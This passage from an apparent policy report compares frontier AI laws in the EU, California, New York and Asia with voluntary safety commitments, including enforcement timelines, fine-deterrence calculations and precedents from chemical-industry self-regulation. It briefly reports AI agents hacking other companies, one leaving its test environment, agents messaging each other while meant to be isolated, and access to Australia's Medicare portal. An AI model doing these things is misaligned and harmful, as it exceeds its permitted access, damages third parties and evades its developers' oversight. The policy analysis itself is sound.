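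The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives incorrect or incomplete answers to a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has required. It must first send the company preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A first fine under these rules could therefore take years to become final.

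### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's stricter duties but not to SB 53. No California official could designate it as covered, and a state department can only recommend changes to the definitions each year.

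Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

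The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. xAI broke a promise but no binding rule when it released Grok 4 without its test results in 2025, whereas a large developer that made a similar omission today could face a penalty.

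The duty to comply gives legal force to promises that companies once made voluntarily. Suppose Norfell is large enough to be covered and its published framework includes its promise about the ten practice networks. If a model breaks into five of them during Norfell's tests and the company still releases it to everyone, the attorney general can sue. But the law doesn't specify how long Norfell must test or what threshold it must set. If the model breaks into only two networks because Norfell tested it for a day with basic tools, Norfell has probably complied, unless it promised better tests in its framework.

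Norfell can also weaken the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on its competitors' actions. The law required the company to explain such a change, but no official had to approve it.

Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The incident reports and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

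The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company classed as large and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a weakness in the company's monitoring would have to rely on other laws if the company dismissed her.

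### Audits and the other state laws

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. A large developer now has to describe how it uses outside assessors, which is a weaker duty because a developer could meet it by saying that it rarely uses them.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with outside checks on AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required frontier developers to undergo an audit. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported in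 October 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, which it did not name, and had issued an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control.

Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, under SB 315. How much the audits reveal will depend on who can conduct them, what companies must show the auditors and who reads the findings.

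New York's governor and legislature agreed to bring the state's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, so the two laws are similar. The main differences are that RAISE requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and sets a higher maximum penalty for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

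### South Korea, China, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further conditions. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is negligible for a frontier developer, so the ministry's power to order corrections may matter more.

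China's binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content. These rules regulate conduct more directly than SB 53 does, and officials can stop a service, but they mostly cover unlawful content, personal data and social stability. China has no law that requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

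Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. It directs businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, so AISI still depends on developers' consent.

The table compares the main laws. Illinois is not in it because its distinctive duty is the audit.

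| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Systems from 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Generative AI services for the public | Businesses that develop or use AI |
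| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes | Security assessment for some services | No specific duty |
| Published framework | Not in full; code signatories publish some summaries | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | No fixed deadline | Under general cybersecurity rules | None |
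| Independent audit | No annual audit; the code expects outside evaluation in many cases | No | No | No | No annual audit of frontier risk | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under general EU law | Yes, for staff who handle severe risks | None in the Act | None in the Act | None specific to frontier AI | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won | Set by other laws | None |
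| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 | August 2023 | September 2025 |

### Duties to act and duties to disclose

A company that manages its risks badly can still meet a duty to disclose by describing this honestly, but a duty of conduct requires it to address the risks. Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes duties of conduct on evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity, and a duty to disclose incidents. South Korea's duty to reduce risks is also a duty of conduct.

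Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as "structured transparency", a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. That description fits the published framework, release reports and incident reports, but it understates the duty to comply with the framework. That duty regulates conduct, though mostly conduct that the developer has chosen. The ban on false statements and the whistleblower protections also go beyond disclosure, making it riskier for a company to publish a framework that its staff know is false.

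Disclosure duties are still quite useful to a government that can't test models, because they produce comparable documents on a schedule, with a penalty for lying. But they do little to help a regulator stop a dangerous release. The Commission's power to require a withdrawal is the clearest instrument for this in the EU and American laws described here, and the Commission has not yet used it publicly.

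### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Act has barely been tested. A rule is in force from the date in the statute, but it is tested only when an authority applies it to a real case, and more fully when a company challenges the decision and a court rules on it.

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

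Accounts differ on the date and legal force of these requests. Mondaq gives 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". His account deserves some weight because his firm represents model providers and saw the supervision firsthand.

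The title matters because EU law often distinguishes a simple request from a formal decision. According to Mondaq, for certain AI systems a company need not answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. The rules for general-purpose models look stricter. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request for information under the Act, as well as for a false or incomplete answer. The requests were therefore probably binding in practice, but calling them "the first binding requests" overstates the evidence until the Commission penalises a refusal or a court rules on one.

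In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies that summer. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that the Commission had not previously named any company that received its requests. "Investigation" is probably too strong a word, because the requests described in October covered the same subjects as those of August, and a month later the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was still saying that investigations could follow.

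On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

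Her remarks are the best evidence so far of how the reporting duty works. The duty produced reports, which a voluntary system doesn't guarantee, but the list was incomplete, and a fine can't make a company report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges companies to use outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside experts. The code of practice does, so a company that hasn't signed the code could dispute her reading.

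### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

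The lawyers have a strong textual argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and using a model to attack another company does not obviously place it on the market. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover development at all.

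The two passages can be reconciled if a developer has to consider risks from development once it brings a model to market, but has no duties for a model it never releases. On that reading, a company could let an experimental model attack a European hospital's computers and face no penalty under the AI Act, though other laws would apply. The official's reading avoids this result, but the Act's wording supports it less well. The answer could also vary between incidents, because developers test both models they already sell and unreleased ones.

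The EU's rule is in force, but it is uncertain whether it applies to the most serious known incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission's guidelines show how it will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The question would reach the court if OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a fine.

### Investigations in the United States

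American authorities opened several inquiries into the same events. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced that the state had served a subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta had already opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations.

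The announcement refers to California laws in general and doesn't mention SB 53, so it is unclear whether this was a test of that statute. The attack also may not have been a "critical safety incident", which normally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is dangerous deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it. A prosecutor could argue that this exception applies because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated. A defence lawyer could reply that the agents were trying to understand a scoring system and that nobody has shown deception.

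The attorney general might have an easier case under the duty to comply with a published framework, if OpenAI's framework promised controls that were not in place. That would depend on the framework's exact wording and on internal records, which a subpoena can obtain. OpenAI seems to have concluded that the law was too weak. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53 but now wanted the state to strengthen it.

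*California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports two more inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Iowa's attorney general led a group from 15 states that sought information from OpenAI. Several of those states, including Alabama and Arkansas, are Republican, so interest in enforcement was not confined to one party.

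| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Public result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | EU AI Office | First requests for information, on safety and on training data | Companies in the safety group replied; the office was studying the answers in November |
| End of September | California attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI in an existing investigation | No penalty announced |
| Confirmed 30 September | FTC | Inquiry into several AI developers | No penalty announced |
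| By 1 October | Attorneys general of 15 states | Request for information from OpenAI | No penalty announced |
| 6 November | EU AI Office | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | No formal finding announced |

The absence of penalties is little evidence of whether the laws are weak, because the EU's powers were four months old and complex investigations often take years. Authorities have been able to get answers quickly from companies that wish to appear cooperative, but nobody yet knows what would happen if a developer refused to answer.

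China has a longer enforcement record, though on different matters. In June 2025 its internet regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. The targets included apps that lacked registration or helped users make deepfakes. The campaign shows that Chinese authorities enforce their rules on public services, but not how they would handle a frontier model that escaped a test.

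### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Congress could override the American state laws before anyone tests them, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law (pre-emption). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting state rules on frontier AI.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then turned to executive measures. A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funds from states with laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House published a legislative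 framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

In July 2026 the FTC voted to consult on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the FTC has this power. EPIC's argument about the president is strong, because a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. The FTC's theory is more complicated, because federal agencies can sometimes override state law if Congress has given them the authority. But a proposed policy statement is not a statute, and no court had endorsed the FTC's theory.

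Federal pressure may still have affected state lawmaking. In February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee unanimously but then died in the Senate.

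In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with one based on notices to the public. xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original law at the time, and no court had ruled. Legislators in both states may have had other reasons, but a lawsuit or a letter can evidently help the administration without a court victory.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations in training. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency,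 outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the central subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although it is arguable whether the word "new" exempts laws already passed.

After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. President Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

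The new version would make federal law a floor, so stricter state rules would survive. Deciding which law is stricter is simple when the two differ in only one respect. If federal law allowed 15 days for an incident report, New York's 72 hours would clearly be more protective. The comparison would be harder if a state law had a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Courts would probably have to decide, and developers would have to comply with both laws in the meantime.

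Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that different state definitions create uncertainty and burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument and the reply from Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of the Utah bill, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point about small businesses has some force for AI law in general but much less for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company can meet both the California and New York deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or sooner when lives are at immediate risk. Conflicting definitions would create more legal work for it, but so far the state laws are similar enough that one framework could probably serve for both.

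## Voluntary commitments and binding rules compared

Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for frontier AI was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties. The voluntary commitments and the laws now cover much the same subjects, so a government can compare them duty by duty. Nobody has yet measured whether an AI law makes anyone safer, but chemical manufacturers, nuclear plants and Indian factories have worked under similar arrangements long enough to provide some evidence, some of which applies to AI.

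### Five duties

| Duty | What the promises add to the law | What the law adds to the promises | What neither requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Frameworks from some companies that the laws don't cover | In California, a penalty for failing to publish or follow it, and a published justification for changes | Official approval of the contents |
| Test before release | Early access for government testers in Britain and the United States | In the EU, a duty to evaluate and attack the model; in California, a published summary of risk assessments | A common set of tests with a pass mark |
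| Stop at a threshold | Safeguards during development at OpenAI's Critical level; a conditional promise to delay at Anthropic | In the EU, an authority that can order a withdrawal; in California, a penalty for ignoring one's own threshold | A fixed limit set by someone outside the company |
| Report incidents | Public accounts of some attacks and failures | A named recipient, deadlines and penalties | A general duty to report near misses or warn the organisation affected |
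| Admit auditors | Employee-like access for evaluators at Anthropic; an outside auditor under the White House Accord | In Illinois, an annual audit from 2028; in the EU, evaluations by the Commission itself | In the EU, in California and under the Accord, an auditor whom the developer does not choose |

Voluntary commitments generally go further than the laws, but companies can abandon them more easily. None of these laws requires the pause that Anthropic once promised, but the company could remove that promise by publishing a new policy. The laws also apply to companies that make no commitments or fail to keep them. A Seoul signatory that never published its framework would now be breaking California law if it had enough revenue and trained a large enough model.

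The most serious gap is in the duty to stop. Suppose Norfell raises its threshold from three practice networks to all ten. It could then sell anyone a model that breaks into nine of them, while keeping its promise and probably complying with California law. The European Commission could still order stricter safeguards, but only after learning of the problem and assessing the danger itself.

### The Medicare case under the new deadlines

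Incident reporting has the most precise legal terms of the five duties, and the access to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 is a useful test of them. The access was discovered sometime in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The table gives the reporting deadline under three sets of rules for the earliest and latest possible discovery dates.

| Rule | Discovery on 1 August | Discovery on 31 August | Would it have applied? |
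|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | Possibly, if the developer had signed |
| California: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not |
| New York: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, because the law takes effect in January 2027 |

A notice on 10 September would have been 5 to 35 days late under the EU code. Under California's rule, it would have been up to 25 days late if the discovery came before 26 August, or up to 5 days early if it came after. New York's 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, which may be later than the discovery.

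The EU duty was already in force, but the access took place in Australia, and if the model was still under test, the developer could argue that the AI Act did not apply. A developer that had not signed the code would have had no fixed deadline. Nothing known about the access suggests that it met California's narrow definition of an incident.

These laws also require developers to send the reports to European, Californian or New York officials. A developer could therefore meet every deadline without telling the Australian government anything, unless another law, such as one on data breaches, required it to.

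The notice came 84 days after the access, and the first 44 to 74 of those days passed before the discovery. None of the three deadlines starts until discovery, so a stricter deadline would have saved at most 40 days. Better monitoring could have saved more time by leading to earlier discovery.

### When a fine deters

A company that considers only money will comply with a rule if the size of the sanction, multiplied by its probability, exceeds what the company would save by breaking the rule. Suppose a company called Norfell has a turnover of €20 billion and could save €50 million by skipping a required safeguard. The maximum EU fine would be €600 million, 12 times the saving, so it would deter Norfell if the probability of paying it exceeded about 8%.

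That may be hard to achieve, because a company pays only if the authority notices the breach, proves it and imposes a fine. If the authority notices three breaches in ten, can prove half of those, and fines the company in half of the proven cases, the probability of a fine is only 7.5%. The fine may also be well below the maximum or arrive years later. The next table shows how the required probability changes. It treats a dollar as equal to a euro and assumes, where stated, that Norfell also loses €300 million of business when the breach becomes public.

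| Sanction | Cost to Norfell | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | €600 million | 8.3% |
| Maximum EU fine, paid five years later and discounted at 10% a year | €373 million | 13.4% |
| One-tenth of the maximum EU fine | €60 million | 83% |
| Maximum EU fine plus lost business | €900 million | 5.6% |
| California's maximum for one violation | €1 million | Cannot deter |
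| California's maximum plus lost business | €301 million | 16.6% |

A maximum fine of about one million per violation cannot deter Norfell by itself, even if punishment is certain. The state would have to fine Norfell the maximum for more than 50 violations to outweigh the saving. California's law therefore relies heavily on the other consequences of a breach becoming public. Customers may leave, and victims may use the breach as evidence in a lawsuit. Damages after a serious accident could be far larger than any fine, although a company can't pay more than it has.

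Reputation is a less reliable deterrent if the public blames the whole industry, because the careless company then suffers only part of the damage. A company that loses access to a market bears more of the loss itself. If the EU provides a fifth of Norfell's turnover, withdrawing its models from the EU for three months would cost it €1 billion in sales.

The more a company would save by breaking a rule, the more likely a fine must be to deter it. If a safeguard would delay a launch by three months and cost Norfell €700 million, even the certainty of the maximum EU fine would not be a sufficient deterrent. Fines are therefore least suited to enforcing the duty to stop, for which the power to withdraw a model matters more. The calculation somewhat underestimates compliance, because many managers obey the law without working out whether doing so is profitable, and their staff may refuse to break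 it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Perhaps the closest precedent for frontier safety frameworks is Responsible Care, which the main US chemical trade association created in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, most notably because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

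King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Dirtier firms were more likely to join the industry's voluntary program. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

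The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms or plants. That method is cautious, but it relies on the minority of firms that joined or left the programme during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could have pointed to large reductions that the programme had not caused.

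A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a more negative conclusion. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, it estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with an average reduction of 4% a year across all the plants. Because firms chose whether to join, the study used instrumental variables, which are factors assumed to affect pollution only through a firm's decision to join. The estimate depends on that assumption, which nobody can fully test.

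The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that it prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents per 100 plants a year. This may be because an explosion is expensive for the company itself, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

Frontier safety frameworks resemble the codes in several ways. Developers choose their own thresholds, mostly judge their own compliance, and suffer when a competitor's accident frightens the public. But only a dozen or so developers have published frameworks, so journalists and officials can watch each one more closely than anyone could watch 1,500 chemical firms. However, US plants had to report their toxic emissions every year, and researchers used those reports to find that members were not improving faster than non-members. AI has no comparable record, so a similar failure could remain hidden for much longer.

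### Outside audits

The chemical association tried to fix the programme's lack of verification by requiring members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

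The certification studies suggest that adding a third party to a weak voluntary programme is not enough to make it work, which casts doubt on the common view that outside checks make such programmes effective. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article about King's research, says that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and this may well be true.

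The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on whom the auditor has to please. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to undergo pollution audits but chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the system for some plants to give auditors reasons to report accurately. The sample contained 473 plants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

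UChicago Urban Labs' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* found that auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. That implies a fall from about 29% of readings to about 6%. Pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had historically been the most likely to face penalties.

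This is the strongest causal evidence among the studies discussed here because it comes from an experiment. It is also consistent with the disappointing results from the chemical industry, since Gujarat's auditors worked within a system of binding limits and penalties. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, companies write the standards for their own controls, and neither the Accord nor an official sets a limit that an auditor could check them against.

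The Gujarat result still needs care when applied to AI. A second auditor can repeat an instrument reading of chimney smoke, but an AI auditor's finding that monitoring is "adequate" is a judgement that others may reasonably dispute. Far fewer people are also able to audit AI. But in both cases, auditors who want to keep a client have a reason to report favourably, and a government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

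### Voluntary programmes under threat of regulation

Environmental agencies have also run voluntary programmes. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed research on many of them and concluded that they work best when regulation is a credible threat, though even then the benefits are mostly small.

The best-studied example is the 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of these chemicals. According to Coglianese and Nash, Khanna and Damon credited participation with a reduction of about 28% in the first three years. But Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began. In the chemical industry, the apparent benefit disappeared when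 Gamper-Rabindran left out two chemicals that firms had to phase out anyway under an international treaty.

Anyone assessing AI commitments could make the same mistake. If a developer that already tests its models for biological risks signs a promise to do so, a study comparing signatories with other companies would wrongly attribute the tests to the promise. The threat of regulation might also have less effect on AI companies. Chemical companies in the early 1990s faced rules that the EPA had already announced, while American AI companies can hope that Congress will override the state laws.

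ISO 14001, a widely used private standard, requires companies to set up a system for managing their environmental impact, which an outside body certifies. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash found that adopting the standard improved compliance with government regulations among about 3,700 US facilities. The improvement was small, as Coglianese and Nash report that in Potoski and Prakash's work, certified facilities spent on average only one week less out of compliance than others. A management system can help a company follow existing rules, but there are still few specific rules for AI.

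Explicit threats can also make companies less likely to keep voluntary commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because a company that expects regular inspections may act differently from one that makes a promise to escape punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through. This suggests that promises about AI are least reliable when they come from the developers a government worries about most.

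*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous internal rules improved environmental performance more. But strict programmes tend to attract few members. The EPA's flagship scheme for environmental leaders had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Low participation would be less of a problem in AI if all the leading developers joined, but a single developer outside the programme could cause a catastrophe.

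Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry, which they had studied, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that another researcher credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also report its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, and had done so twice by the time of the study. In one case the regulator shut down a plant.

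Frontier AI also has few members, but it has more competition and no regulator with comparable knowledge of each site. The Frontier Model Forum could copy the institute's inspections, but reporting a member's unsafe monitoring would achieve much less if nobody could order that member to stop.

### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures can take effect sooner than binding rules. Anthropic activated its classifiers against biological misuse in May 2025, before the EU's duties for frontier models applied and seven months before California's law took effect. Developers also know more about their own systems than any legislature does, and they can correct a mistake in weeks. A company that agrees with a precaution may apply it more intelligently than one that only wants to satisfy an inspector.

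Voluntary programmes also appeal because they save money, though they save less than it seems. Coglianese and Nash report that the EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. They also note the worry that such programmes make a problem look solved and so weaken the political case for more effective rules.

The strongest objection to relying on voluntary commitments is that a company can weaken them as quickly as it can improve them. Anthropic used its freedom to revise its policy both to correct unworkable tests and to drop its unconditional promise to pause. Companies' expertise is not a sufficient reason to rely on their commitments either, because the people who understand a model best often have a financial interest in its release. Still, companies can take precautions sooner than governments can pass laws, so a government that discouraged voluntary measures while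 preparing a law would leave people less safe in the meantime.

### The case for binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that a company may want everyone to be careful but still gain by being careless itself. Suppose Norfell and a rival each earn €1 billion a year. A safeguard costs €100 million. If only one adopts it, that company also loses €200 million of business to the other. Each company without the safeguard adds €125 million to both companies' expected losses from an accident, because an accident would harm the whole industry. Norfell's expected profits are then as follows.

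| | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Norfell adds the safeguard | €900 million | €575 million |
| Norfell does not | €1,075 million | €750 million |

Norfell earns €175 million more without the safeguard, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither adopts it and each earns €750 million, although each would earn €900 million if both adopted it. A promise to adopt the safeguard does not change these earnings, but an expected penalty above €175 million would make adopting it more profitable. With a maximum fine of €600 million, that requires a probability of just over 29% that a company without the safeguard is fined.

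Under binding rules, a government can compel a company to hand over records and punish it for lying, which makes the company's statements more credible. Under voluntary commitments, the government has to trust the company or hope that it lets outsiders inspect it.

Opponents reply that a rule binds only the companies in its jurisdiction. If the rival is in another country and doesn't sell to the EU, a European fine leaves Norfell with the same choice, and perhaps with fewer customers. Models with open weights make this problem worse. The law may also require the wrong safeguard, so that companies spend money on it instead of on a better one. These objections are good reasons to choose rules carefully and coordinate with other countries. They are weaker against duties to report incidents or disclose tests, which cost little and put a company at only a slight disadvantage.

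### The case for mixed forms

A mixed system is meant to use developers' expertise while making their promises enforceable. The EU's code of practice and California's requirement that developers follow a published framework are examples. The evidence from other industries mostly supports such systems, because the more successful schemes had the backing of a regulator.

But California's approach can penalize careful developers that make specific promises. If Norfell promises to test every model for six weeks and stops after five, the state can sue. A rival that promises only "appropriate testing" faces little legal risk. So lawyers will advise developers to promise less, and frameworks could become vaguer just as they become enforceable. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, such as a measurable threshold and a minimum testing period for each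 severe risk. California's list of required subjects is not enough, because a company can address them all vaguely.

The EU's code avoids some of this by giving every signatory the same measures, but it takes time to revise, and companies that helped shape it may defend measures they already had. A company can also decline to sign, but that is a serious loophole only if the Commission lacks the staff to examine the company's own methods.

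### Why nobody has isolated the effect of an AI law

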